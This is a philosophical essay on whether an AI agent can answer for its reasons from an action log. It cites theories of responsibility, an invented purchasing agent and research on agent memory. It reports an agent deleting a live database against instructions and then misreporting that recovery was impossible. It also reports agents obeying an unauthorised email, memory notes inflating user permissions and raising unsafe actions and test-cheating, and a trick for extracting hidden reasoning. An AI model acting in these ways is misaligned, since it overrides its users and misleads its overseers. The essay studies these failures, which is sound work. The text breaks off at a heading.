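# Whether an agent can give its reasons from a record of what it did

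## What it means to answer for an action

To answer for an action is to give one's reasons for it. A doctor who stops a treatment, or a friend who fails to turn up, can expect to be asked why. The questioner wants to know what the other person saw in favor of the action, not just what caused it, so that she can accept the reason, dispute it or hold it against him. Philosophers discuss this exchange as part of the theory of moral responsibility, and they have mostly had in mind human adults, who answer from their own memories.

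The same question arises for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that open files, send messages and place orders on someone's behalf. An agent works in sessions, each a single continuous run, and after a session ends the agent keeps only what it or the surrounding software has stored. When a customer asks on Tuesday about something the agent did on Monday, the agent may have nothing from Monday except an action log, a time-ordered record of what it did, such as the files it opened, the tools it called and the messages it sent. Whether a reply based on that log counts as answering for the action depends on what answering requires.

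The log settles causal responsibility fairly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from moral responsibility with the case of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion. If she had no reason to expect the explosion, she still caused it, but it is doubtful that she is to blame. A log can show who flipped the switch, but a critic would go on to ask what she expected and what she was trying to do.

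### From two senses of responsibility to three

The current vocabulary comes from a dispute between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Wolf criticised theories on which people are responsible for whatever expresses their "real self", roughly the conduct that comes from their own values. She thought such theories account for only a superficial kind of responsibility, since earthquakes and defective tyres also have bad qualities and cause harm, but nobody discredits them for it.

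Watson replied in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) by distinguishing two senses of responsibility. An action is attributable to an agent when it expresses something about her, such as her character or commitments. She is accountable for it when others may blame or sanction her for flouting a demand. Watson relied on an example from Peter van Inwagen, which Smith (2006) quotes in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*. A colleague of van Inwagen's who claims not to believe in moral responsibility learns that someone has stolen his books, and remarks that it was a shoddy thing to do. Van Inwagen thought the remark showed that the colleague did believe in moral responsibility. Watson thought it was consistent with the colleague's claim, because the colleague can attribute the theft to the thief, as a person who cares little about standards of conduct, without supposing that anyone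 is entitled to reproach or punish him. In Watson's view, accountability requires more than authorship because it exposes a person to adverse treatment, which is fair only if she had a decent opportunity to avoid it.

Smith doubts that there can be an intermediate judgment of this kind. As a child she failed a school doctor's hearing test and was mortified, but nobody had grounds to reproach her for it. If calling the thief "shoddy" grades him as the doctor graded her hearing, then Wolf was right that the judgment is superficial. If it condemns him, it already treats him as answerable for what he did.

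Watson treated answerability as part of attributability, describing an action's author as "in an important sense answerable" for it. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gave the idea a much larger role. Scanlon held people responsible for their judgment-sensitive attitudes, which reflect what a person takes herself to have reason to think, feel or do, and normally change when she changes her mind about those reasons. These attitudes need not be chosen. Someone may distrust a neighbour without ever having decided to, but it still makes sense to ask for her reasons, as it would not for her heartbeat. On this approach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act that reflects the agent's judgment is open to blame whether or not she controlled it or had a fair start in life. In *Morality and Responsibility*, a collection of his papers, Scanlon (2025) still denies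 that blame requires control. However, he now finds the notion of blame too broad to look for its conditions as such, and asks instead what each particular moral reaction requires.

The three-way division of responsibility comes from David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), in which he argued that Scanlon and his followers conflated the first two senses and neglected the third. An agent is answerable for an action when others can intelligibly ask for its reasons for acting. To distinguish answerability from attributability, Shoemaker described the mother of a serial killer, who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Her caring shows who she is, but he thought it rests on no reasons, so she would have none to give if asked to justify it.

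*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith 2012), a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Smith and Shoemaker disagree about a mother who cannot stop caring about her son. Smith argues that a woman who had given the boy up at birth and never seen him again would presumably not feel this care, so the mother's history with him looks like a reason for it, even if she also sees stronger reasons against it. Smith admits that she cannot prove this reading and that Shoemaker cannot prove his. She puts more weight on a comparison with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which also explains much of what a person feels and does. Most of us do not hold a person responsible for having the disorder, and Smith thinks the best explanation is that we do not regard her as answerable for it.

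### Anniversary and Cheating

Shoemaker told two stories about a married couple, George and Martha, to separate answerability from accountability. In Anniversary, Martha hints every year at the present she would like, and every year George misses the hints and brings her carnations, her least favourite flowers. Eventually she stops hinting and stops looking forward to the day. She is disappointed in him, but keeps it to herself and wants no penalty. In Cheating, Martha finds proof that George has been having several affairs, and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thought George was only answerable in Anniversary, where Martha can assess his reasons for acting, think less of him and expect less of him in future. He thought George was also accountable in Cheating, and so liable to anger and sanction, because he had flouted a demand that defines the relationship.

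Smith sees one kind of responsibility in both stories. George is answerable each time because his conduct reflects his judgments about what matters, and the two failures differ only in seriousness. She supports this with a variation on Anniversary in which Martha finally loses patience and tells George, with evident resentment, that she does not like carnations. Neither George nor the marriage has changed, so it would be odd if her outburst had moved him from one kind of responsibility to another.

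The variation works well against a definition of accountability in terms of sanctions. But Smith notes that Shoemaker also defined accountability by the kind of norm the agent has broken. The variation has less force against that definition, because shouting about carnations does not turn them into a breach of the marriage's basic terms. Smith can still say that breaking a basic norm is just a graver failure, but then the disagreement looks almost entirely about words.

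Shoemaker (2015), in *Responsibility From the Margins*, gives each sense of responsibility its own capacities and emotions. Attributability concerns an agent's character, and its emotions are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns her judgment about the worth of her reasons, and its emotions are pride and regret. Accountability concerns her regard for others, and its emotions are gratitude and anger. A person can have the capacities for one sense and lack those for another. Talbert (2016), in a review of the same title, reports Shoemaker's suggestion that some autistic people can weigh reasons perfectly well, and so are answerable, but are not accountable because their capacity for empathy is impaired. Shoemaker suggests the reverse for some adults with mild intellectual disabilities, who would be accountable but not answerable. If Shoemaker is right about even one of these groups,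 seriousness cannot be the whole difference between answerability and accountability, since anger at the same grave act would be fitting towards one person and not towards another. Talbert is not persuaded that anger depends on the other party's ability to take it in, since people are angry with the dead.

Philosophers disagree about how many kinds of responsibility there are. Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, a survey of the field, finds theories that recognise one, two or three kinds, and some that divide responsibility in other ways. But Smith and Shoemaker agree that to ask an agent to answer for an action is to ask for the considerations she took to justify it.

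### Kinds of reason

Smith gives the example of asking someone "Why are you so short?" The asker can at most want an explanation, perhaps the person's genes or childhood diet, because her height doesn't reflect her judgment and she has nothing to defend. Facts about genes or diet are merely explanatory reasons, and a doctor can supply them as well as she can, or better.

The word "reason" has two further uses when applied to actions. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which the agent acted. A justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the action, whether or not it moved the agent. Suppose a driver slows down outside a school, where children are about, because he wants to look at a car for sale across the road. The children are a good justifying reason for slowing down, but his motivating reason is the car for sale. If the road also runs uphill, the gradient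 is a merely explanatory reason for some of the lost speed. If his passenger asks why he slowed down and he mentions the children, everything he says about them may be true, but he has offered a justifying reason as if it were his motivating one, which is what rationalisation means.

People rationalise without noticing. Smith discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who has argued that moral judgment usually comes from quick intuition and that people often come up with their reasoning for it afterwards. She thinks his findings are compatible with her view, since a quick intuition may itself embody a judgment about reasons. She may well be right, but that doesn't help the passenger learn what the driver's judgment was.

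The legal philosopher John Gardner offers a motive for this habit in *The Mark of Responsibility*. He argues that rational beings want to explain themselves in terms of reasons, so they look for a justification first and fall back on an excuse if they find none. An excuse, in his sense, concedes that the act was not justified but still explains it by way of reasons, though they are not exactly reasons for doing it. For example, someone might say, "I thought the gun was unloaded, and I had good grounds for thinking so."

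An agent asked to answer for an action should therefore identify the consideration that moved it, and be ready to defend that consideration or admit that it cannot. The driver who talks about the children gives a good defense but fails to identify the consideration behind the action.

An agent can be open to such a request without being able to meet it. For Smith, an agent is open "in principle" to the demand for justification when the demand makes sense for that sort of thing. This holds even if nobody around is entitled to ask and the agent has forgotten its reasons. Whether the agent can answer depends on what it can say when someone does ask. George is open to the question about the carnations, but he may have nothing to say when Martha asks it.

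Shoemaker, as Smith reads him, holds that a demand for reasons is intelligible only if the agent is aware of the judgments behind her attitude and endorses them. Smith finds this too strict and gives a good counterexample, in which a person sincerely avows racial equality but still treats a stranger's race as a reason not to trust him. The person would not recognise this judgment if someone described it to her, yet it makes sense to demand that she defend it. If such demands made sense only when people were aware of their judgments, people could avoid them by lacking self-knowledge.

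### The cancelled order

An invented case puts these distinctions to work. A company uses an AI agent to do its purchasing. On Monday the agent deals with one supplier, and its action log for the session has five entries:

1. Opened the inbox.
2. Opened the delivery history.
3. Opened the contract.
4. Cancelled the supplier's order.
5. Sent a notice.

Company procedure requires the agent to check the delivery history and the contract before cancelling any order. On Tuesday, someone asks the agent why it cancelled the order. Monday's session is over, and the new session contains only the log.

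Three motivating reasons fit the five entries: the supplier had been delivering late, a rival had offered a lower price, or the inbox contained an email telling the agent to cancel, from someone with no authority to order it. The agent had to check deliveries (the second entry) and prices (the third) whatever its reason was, so those entries don't show which reason it acted on. The first entry doesn't either, since a complaint about lateness or a rival's quotation could have arrived in the inbox just as easily as the email.

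The moral verdict depends on the agent's reason, although the supplier loses the same order either way. "Freedom and Resentment" (P. F. Strawson, 1962), as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the general point that we respond quite differently to the same injury when it is inflicted by accident and when it is inflicted out of contempt. If the agent acted because of late deliveries, it held the supplier to its side of the bargain, and the supplier has little to complain about unless the delays were trivial. If it acted because of the lower price, it put a saving ahead of the supplier's reliance on the order. The contract may permit that, but the supplier can still resent it, and other suppliers have good reason to take note.

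If the agent acted on the email, the fault is different. The agent may have shown no disregard for the supplier, but it let an outsider decide the company's business, and the company has the first complaint. The agent may also have an excuse in Gardner's sense, if the message imitated a manager's well enough to deceive a careful reader. The remedy differs too, since a company that learns of the email will want to change how its agent checks who is giving it instructions, which would not help in a dispute about lateness.

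Suppose, finally, that the supplier really had been late. Lateness would then be a justifying reason for the cancellation in all three versions, including the two in which it played no part in the decision. If a new session replied "the deliveries were late", its answer would be true and relevant, but in those two versions it would be giving a justification that was not the reason for the action, as the driver did with the children.

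All of this holds whether or not software can deserve blame. The theories of Watson, Scanlon, Shoemaker and Smith concern people, and an AI agent may lack some of the capacities those theories require. The example assumes only that some consideration led the agent to act as it did on Monday. If the blame belongs with the company that deployed the agent, the company still has to find out which consideration it was before it knows what to apologise for and to whom.

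There are four competing views on whether the log is enough. The first is that the agent is answerable for the cancellation even if nothing now preserves its reasons, so a thin log limits what it can say but does not excuse it from answering. The second, stricter view is that even a full log is never enough, because an agent that answers must know its reasons first-hand, as the one who acted on them. The third is that an agent can infer its own reasons from its conduct and circumstances, as it can anyone else's, so the log is enough whenever it supports the inference. The fourth is that to answer for an act is to justify or disown it now, so the log only has to show the new session what it is being asked to justify or disown.

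## What the records of AI agents keep and leave out

All four views depend on what the agent's record contains, and the five-entry log in the example has less detail than most. The model inside an agent works only from its context, the text it can take in at one time, so a stored record helps on Tuesday only if a program adds it to the context. Five kinds of record might be available.

| Record | Who writes it | When | What it holds |
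|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | The software running the agent | As each action happens | Actions only |
| Transcript | The user, the model and its tools | As the conversation proceeds | Instructions, results, and any reasons that someone states |
| Reasoning trace | The model | Before it acts or replies | Considerations for and against, if the model wrote any |
| Context summary | Usually a model | When the context fills up | Whatever its writer selects |
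| Retrieval memory | Usually a model | During or after a task | Preferences and lessons for later tasks |

### Logs and transcripts

The action log records what the agent did but not its reasons. The software running the agent writes the entries, so the model can't easily misreport an action there, and tamper-evident logging can reveal whether anyone changed the entries afterwards.

A transcript also records the content of what the agent read. For the purchasing agent, that would include the text of the emails it opened and the dates in the delivery history. If none of those emails told the agent to cancel, a reader could rule out one of the three possible reasons. If one of them did, the supplier was late, and a rival was cheaper, all three would remain possible.

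Transcripts can also expire. OpenAI saves each response for 30 days by default, according to its October 2026 documentation. Developers can switch storage off, or attach the response to a stored conversation that has no such limit. If a supplier complains after six weeks, whether the transcript still exists may depend on which setting the company chose.

Sometimes an agent comes close to giving its reason as it acts. Several of Anthropic's recent Claude models can write a progress update before they use a tool, saying what they have found and what they will do next. *Thinking*, an Anthropic developer guide, describes an agent that finds that some login code doesn't refresh an expired token and announces that it is adding the missing step. However, the models can skip these updates, and they write fewer of them in long chains of tool calls. Developers normally have to change a default setting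 to see the updates, and even then they receive a summary.

An incident from July 2025 shows how much a user can learn from an agent's actions and conversation. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to screenshots he posted, it then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. When Lemkin asked why, the agent replied that it had seen empty query results and panicked. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

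Lemkin could check most of this. His instruction was in the conversation, the data was gone, and the successful restoration showed that the agent was wrong about recovery. A log of the queries could have shown whether they came back empty. But nothing he published could show whether the agent had "panicked". People often say they panicked after doing something indefensible, so a model trained on human writing could produce that sentence whatever had led it to run the command.

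### What happens to the reasoning

A reasoning trace from the moment of the deletion would have been better evidence if such traces are faithful, which is disputed. Some actions have no trace. Claude can skip its reasoning when a request looks simple, and on models that let a developer force a tool call, no reasoning precedes the forced call.

Even when a trace exists, the agent may not have access to it in later turns. A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response, including its tool calls. For some time, the usual practice was to discard the reasoning after each turn. OpenAI introduced hidden reasoning with its o1 models in September 2024, and Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* pointed out that developers paid for this text without seeing it. A reply in the forum thread *How does multi-turn conversation work in the o1-preview Chat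 Completion API?* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which said that o1 discarded its reasoning after producing an answer. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described a similar arrangement, in which the company's servers automatically removed earlier reasoning. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still described reasoning as being discarded between turns, but it advised developers to pass the reasoning back during a series of tool calls.

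In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) worked out what an agent loses when its reasoning isn't kept from one turn to the next. The host in Hangman chooses a secret word and tells the player which guessed letters it contains. If a model playing host chose the word in its reasoning and that reasoning is gone, it has only the public conversation to go on at the next turn. Suppose the conversation so far, H, fits two words, and the player next guesses x, a letter found in only one of them. The rules require a different reply for each word. But the model draws its reply from a probability distribution π(· | H, x), which depends only on the conversation and the guess. The distribution is the same whichever word the model had chosen, so the model can't be reliably right in both cases.

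To test this, Baldelli and colleagues paused each game while several words were still possible and split it into branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. A consistent host confirms the word it revealed and rejects the rest. Ordinary chat models failed regardless of size, as did systems with retrieval memory. Agents were consistent when given private notes that they updated and received back on every turn.

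The same argument applies to reasons. Monday's log is consistent with three reasons for cancelling the order. A new session that has only the log will name each reason with a fixed probability, whichever was the real one. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one reason has no more than a one-in-three chance of being named when it is the real one. The session could still usually be right if purchasing agents nearly always cancel for lateness, but it would be relying on that general pattern and would give the same answer when the cause was a fraudulent email.

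Baldelli and colleagues also tried keeping all the hidden reasoning from turn to turn. They regarded this as an upper bound rather than a practical design, because the traces are so long. OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless made it the default on their newer models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, as it stood in September 2026, GPT-5.6 reuses the available reasoning from all earlier turns by default, whereas OpenAI's previous models default to the current turn. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists persisted reasoning among that model's features. According to Anthropic's guide, by November 2026 Claude Opus models from 4.5 onwards, Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards, and all Fable and Mythos models kept the reasoning from every earlier turn. Anthropic still strips it on older Claude models.

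An agent explaining an action may be able to consult its earlier reasoning, while the person asking has at best another model's paraphrase to compare with the answer. OpenAI does not show developers the raw reasoning of its reasoning models, but provides a summary on request. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy, which the developer stores and sends back with the next message, along with an optional summary written by a different model. No setting returns the original text. Several Claude models may also refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in a reply. "Show me exactly what you were thinking" might well count as such a request, though an ordinary "Why did you cancel the order?" doesn't necessarily.

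Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking* says the encryption is meant to prevent distillation, or training a rival model on another model's output. Some users had found that they could make Claude print the contents of an encrypted block of reasoning by editing the conversation before it. For newer models, Anthropic therefore checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that originally preceded it. The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other models. On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic's reasons include privacy, since a leaked transcript should not expose the reasoning inside it, but an outside investigator who receives the transcript legitimately cannot read that reasoning either.

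If the company saved the purchasing agent's whole conversation from Monday, it can add Tuesday's question at the end, and a model that keeps earlier reasoning can use Monday's when it answers. If the company pastes the action log into a new conversation, the model won't have that reasoning. Changing models can have the same effect. Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning written by Fable 5.1, so a company that switched from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 overnight would lose Monday's reasoning, and by default it would get no error message.

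People can more easily read the reasoning of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers one family of these models, whose reasoning is plain text that the operator can save. But OpenAI tells developers to drop that reasoning from the context when the conversation continues after the model's final answer.

### Summaries and retrieved notes

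When a long session fills the context, a program replaces the earlier turns with a summary, a process developers call compaction. In the simple form recommended by Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a developer guide with the same title as the help-centre article, the next request contains only the summary and the new instruction, so none of the earlier reasoning remains. Anthropic reports that this performs about as well as more elaborate methods for most workloads. That is believable, since an agent can continue purchasing well from a summary that says "order cancelled, supplier notified". Developers can write their own instructions for the summary, and a company could use them to ask for the reason behind each decision. It would get a paraphrase written some time after the decision, which is still better than having no record of the reason.

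Retrieval memory carries information from one session to another, in three steps:

1. **Storing.** A model condenses a run into a note, usually once the task is over. In Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, each note has a title, a summary of the experience and a reusable principle, and the system deliberately filters out details specific to the task.
2. **Searching.** When a new task arrives, software scores the stored notes against it, often by how similar the tasks are, and selects the best few. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, allowed at most two notes per question.
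3. **Placing.** The software inserts the selected notes into the context before the agent starts work. The model then reads them along with everything else.

The scoring in the second step matters to anyone asking about the past. Xu and colleagues treat a note's usefulness as uncertain and model it with a Beta(α, β) distribution, where α is the evidence that the note will help with the current task and β is the evidence that it won't. The expected usefulness is α/(α + β). The system draws a random value from each note's distribution and retrieves the notes with the highest values, so it still occasionally tries notes with little evidence behind them. To learn which notes help, the system compares the agent's result with all the retrieved notes to its result with one of them left out. A note's score rises if the agent succeeds with it and fails without it.

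This is a sensible way to choose notes for the next job, but a note recording that Monday's order was cancelled because of an email would earn no credit unless it also helped the agent do something later. Tan and colleagues similarly found, in experiments with questions that have no answer, that reliability depends less on storing more experience than on preserving guidance that transfers. With one of their two models, memory raised the share of acceptable responses to such questions by about 11 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 2. The agent had mostly learned from the notes to be more careful.

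### What a run loses when it becomes a lesson

Condensing a run can also change what the user appears to have said. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had five Claude models do 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user objected in one of six ways, for example by saying that it didn't need to keep asking. The agent then finished the job and wrote a note for future sessions. Of the 599 notes, 93% gave the agent broader permission than the user had, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale. One note ended with "Just proceed," after stating that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions.

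Liang and colleagues then placed these notes in fresh sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, where the agent should have asked the user or run a check before acting. Without any memory, two of the models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81% of episodes and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%. Raw transcripts of the same chores also raised the rate, to between 10 and 60% for the two models, so condensing can't be the whole explanation. Part of the problem is how models apply a memory, even an accurate one.

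The transcript still has an advantage when someone asks an agent for its reasons. Suppose the agent makes a large payment without checking and then explains that the user doesn't want to confirm things. This may well be why it didn't check. But the user gave no such general permission, and only the transcript of the original chore would show this.

In another experiment in *The Memory Trap*, agents repaired software tests that had gone out of date. Updating each test was right because the project's history showed that the developers had changed the program's behaviour on purpose. The agents often wrote down a rule to update a test when it disagrees with the program, but left out the fact that had made this right. On a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, notes of this kind raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, though Fable 5's rate hardly changed.

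Lessons can also be wrong about the run they came from. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. They used a language model to find where each failed run departed from a successful one. The model traced 52% of the failures to a memory item that the agent had followed, and in 20% of all the failures the item itself was wrong. It found no link to memory in the other 48%, and agents vary from run to run anyway, so these shares are rough. Their explanation for the wrong items is persuasive. The writer of a lesson normally knows only whether the run succeeded, and has to guess which of its many actions made the difference.

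A lesson gives a reason why something worked, such as "checking the contract first avoided a penalty". Even if that guess is correct, it doesn't answer the question put to the purchasing agent, which was why it acted as it did. The agent may have checked the contract only because procedure required it. If a later session reads the lesson and gives the penalty as its reason for checking, it is rationalising, and the note makes this easy.

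Lee and colleagues propose WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to an account of why the original run succeeded or failed, and to the full run, including the agent's reasoning at each turn. The agent starts from the lessons and opens the run if a lesson is unclear, conflicts with another or comes from a failure. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and links. The links also reduced how often the agent failed tasks it normally solved without memory, from 6.5% to 4.5%.

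Lee and colleagues scored the agents on new tasks and did not ask them to explain what they had done in old ones. But in Tuesday's session, the agent could follow the same link from a lesson about late suppliers back to what it read and wrote on Monday. In the simulated text worlds, the agents opened an earlier run or its summary in only 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones.

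## The view that an agent can be answerable for reasons it has forgotten

Suppose the transcript of Monday's session has expired and nobody kept the purchasing agent's reasoning. On Tuesday the supplier asks why the agent cancelled the order, but the agent has only its five log entries and no way to find out. On the first of the four views, the agent is still answerable for the cancellation, and the gap in its record affects only what it can say in reply.

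The view comes from Smith, who calls her theory the rational relations view. She holds that people are responsible for something if and only if it is rationally connected to their evaluative judgments, which are their often unspoken judgments about what counts in favour of what. Most actions, beliefs and emotions have that connection, and so do many unintended omissions. *Answering for the past* (Ramsoomair 2021) suggests checking for it by asking whether the behaviour would still have happened if the person's values on the matter had been different. Someone who forgets his partner's birthday doesn't choose to forget, but he would probably have remembered if the day had mattered more to him.

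The cancellation passes this check whichever of the three reasons was the real one. An agent that cancelled because of late deliveries, for example, would have let the order stand if it had thought lateness trivial. The agent is therefore answerable. For Smith, this means that others may criticise it if the judgment behind the act breaches a moral norm, but an answerable agent may have done nothing wrong.

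Smith claims in a footnote that forgetting doesn't cancel the demand for reasons if two conditions hold. The agent must have taken some reasons to justify the act, even if it never consciously considered them, and it must be "reasonable to expect the agent to defend them". Losing the record of an act can't change whether the agent had reasons when it acted, but it's harder to say whether anyone can reasonably expect the agent to defend them once the record is gone.

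### Shoemaker's condition

Hubbs reports in *Answerability without Answers* (2013) that Shoemaker's 2011 paper set a stricter condition, on which a demand for justification presupposes that the agent, "as he is", can give a reason-based account of what he did. Such a demand is a form of communication, so what one person can sensibly demand depends on what the other can do. Shoemaker applied this to the serial killer's mother, and to a woman who still cares about an abusive former boyfriend although she believes he doesn't deserve it. Neither woman has reasons to offer, so he thought demanding them was pointless and concluded that neither is answerable for her caring.

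The purchasing agent seems to escape in the same way, but that depends on what "can" means. A driver who has lost her keys can't drive home tonight, though she still knows how to drive. Similarly, Tuesday's session can weigh reasons as well as Monday's could, and just doesn't know which reason the agent acted on. According to Talbert, Shoemaker's 2015 book ties answerability to a general competence to see the reasons against an act as reasons, so that someone can ask the agent why it acted instead of refraining. A new session of the same model presumably has that competence if Monday's session had it. The conflict with Smith arises only if we read "can" more narrowly, as the words "as he is" suggest, so that an agent must be able to give its reasons for this act now.

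### When "Why?" has no answer

Hubbs defends Smith by pointing out that people ask "Why?" with more than one aim. Sometimes they want information. If a friend turns down bacon at breakfast, for example, you may wonder whether she has an allergy or a religious objection. At other times they want a person to defend or disavow what she did, and asking can achieve this even when there is no information to get.

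Hubbs takes his main example from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, who described intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies. She noticed cases in which the question "has and yet has not application". A petty thief may say that he just felt like it, or that he doesn't know why he did it. He has no justification to give, but he accepts the question, whereas someone who took the thing believing it was her own could reject it. Hubbs argues that the thief can still respond by giving up any claim that the theft was legitimate, even though he can't undo it. The two women can similarly admit that their caring is unjustified, even if they can't stop.

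A defender of Shoemaker might object that the thief controlled his hands, while the women don't control their feelings. Hubbs replies that this begs the question, because Smith developed her theory partly to explain why people are responsible for attitudes they don't control.

The case for holding the purchasing agent answerable is in one respect stronger than the case for holding the thief answerable. Smith requires that there were reasons. The thief never had much of one, and a sceptic could doubt that a passing impulse to steal involves any. The purchasing agent had a reason and lost it, so the question put to it has a true answer, even if nobody can now give it.

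The agent also cannot reject the question by pleading ignorance. Anscombe imagined a man pumping water into a house who doesn't know that someone has poisoned it. If we ask why he is pumping poison, he can refuse to justify the act under that description because he didn't know at the time that the water was poisoned. (Hubbs adds that he may still have to justify his ignorance.) The purchasing agent knew on Monday that it was cancelling an order and, if it acted on the email, that it was following an instruction in it. It cannot refuse on the man's grounds, even though it had forgotten this by Tuesday.

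Hubbs's argument applies less well to the agent's reply. When the thief says he just felt like it, he admits that he had no justification, so he knows enough to disavow the theft. The agent's reply, "I have no record of my reason," leaves open whether the reason was good. If the reason was months of late deliveries and the agent disavows the cancellation, it admits to a wrong that may never have happened. If the reason was the email and the agent defends the cancellation, it defends a decision that an outsider made for it. The supplier can properly ask the agent the question, but the agent doesn't know which of Hubbs's two replies it should give.

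### A status and an ability

"Answerable" can describe an agent's status, meaning that others may properly ask it for its reasons, or its ability to give them. An agent could have the status without the ability, much as a debtor who loses all her money still owes the debt. Smith is describing the status. Gardner, in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, is describing the ability when he defines "basic responsibility" as being able to explain oneself.

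Some of the dispute disappears once we separate the two. Smith can agree that the purchasing agent cannot give its reason, and Shoemaker can agree that it had one. But Shoemaker also makes answerability depend on being able to give the reason, and on the narrow reading this has odd results. Suppose the agent saved a note of its reason on Monday, someone deleted the note overnight, and a technician found a backup on Thursday. The agent would be answerable on Monday, not on Tuesday or Wednesday, and again from Thursday, though nothing about the cancellation or the supplier's loss had changed.

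The same reading would also let people escape questions by destroying records. McDougal (2024) similarly objects in *Amnesia and Punishment* that if offenders deserved punishment only for crimes they remember, they could manipulate how much punishment they deserve. Pruss (2025) gives the example of a hero whose heroic act gives him amnesia. The hero still deserves his reward, so amnesia does not automatically cancel what people deserve, and Pruss thinks this holds for bad acts as well as good ones.

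That last step is rather hasty, since a reward does no harm to someone who can't remember earning it. McDougal better explains our unease about punishing people with amnesia. If they can't recover their motives, they can't fully understand their part in bringing the punishment on themselves, and he takes this as a ground for mercy. Desert and answerability are different, but a similar distinction seems right for answerability. Forgetting can give others a reason to treat an agent more gently without changing whether it is the right one to ask.

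Shoemaker could fall back on the claim that it is pointless to ask someone who can't reply. Talbert's comments on anger suggest that this is not enough to make his case. Anger at a committed Mafioso does not seem out of place, even when we expect no useful moral conversation with him.

If Smith is right about the status, the purchasing agent would be just as answerable with an empty action log as with a full one. The log affects the agent's ability to reply, which varies with the question. O'Brien (2021), in *Answerability Without Reasons*, argues that many "Why?" questions are not about reasons. Suppose a woman intends to take the number 78 bus into town, but when two buses arrive together she steps onto the 550. A friend who knows her plan asks why she isn't getting on the 78. He is asking about what O'Brien calls a practical standard, a requirement she has to meet to do what she set out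 to do, rather than asking her to weigh up the case for going to town.

The log is useful for answering questions of this kind. If someone asks what the contract had to do with cancelling an order, the agent can reply that company procedure requires it to check the contract first, and that the third entry shows it opened the file. If the agent had skipped this step, the lapse would have been visible in the log. But the supplier can't learn from the agent's compliance with procedure what reasons it saw for cancelling.

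### Expecting a defence

Smith also requires that it be reasonable to expect the agent to defend its reasons. If "expect" means "predict", the purchasing agent fails this requirement, because anyone who has seen the log can predict that the agent will not give an informed defence. If "expect" means "require", we need to know how it can be reasonable to require an agent to defend reasons it cannot identify.

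Smith might say that cancelling an order meets the requirement if it is the sort of thing agents can defend. Her view that agents are open to such demands "in principle" suggests this. But then the requirement would rule out little, because anything an agent does for reasons is of that sort.

Her examples make the requirement look easier to meet than it is, because many of them involve attitudes that the person still has. Someone who says she believes in racial equality but distrusts a stranger because of his race can defend the judgment behind her distrust, or try to change it, once someone points it out, because it still influences her. The judgment behind Monday's cancellation influenced what the agent did that day but no longer does so.

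Ramsoomair extends Smith's theory to past acts by linking them to the agent's present values. She argues that an answer has to involve reasons the agent holds now, or it would only explain history. She illustrates this with Alex, the violent narrator of *A Clockwork Orange*. If Alex slowly grows out of violence, or a treatment makes him too sick to act on his desires, his values have altered, but he remains answerable for his crimes. If brainwashing replaced his values with new ones, he would no longer be answerable for those crimes.

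By this standard, Tuesday's session is probably still answerable if it runs the same model under the same instructions, since it would presumably weigh late deliveries much as Monday's did. This is less clear if the company changed models overnight. Ramsoomair asks whether a person remains "saliently similar" in the relevant respects, and two models trained for office work may well treat suppliers similarly.

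Even so, an agent can hold a reason without knowing whether it acted on it. Tuesday's session may regard both lateness and a lower price as good reasons to cancel, and be able to argue well for either, but it can't tell which, if either, was its own reason. Ramsoomair's account explains why the new session could be the right one to ask, but not how it could know which reason to defend.

On a more promising reading, whether an agent is answerable depends on what people could reasonably have expected of it when it acted. Imagine a manager who turned down a job applicant three years ago and can't remember why. If her employer told her at the time to keep notes in case applicants asked, it is reasonable to expect her to defend the decision, and "I don't remember" is a poor reply. If the decision was minor and nobody had ever asked about such things, it would be harsh to insist that she defend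 it. On this reading, Smith's view is less permissive than it looks. An agent that lost its reasons might cease to be answerable for them, but only if it wasn't at fault for losing them.

### Fault for losing the reasons

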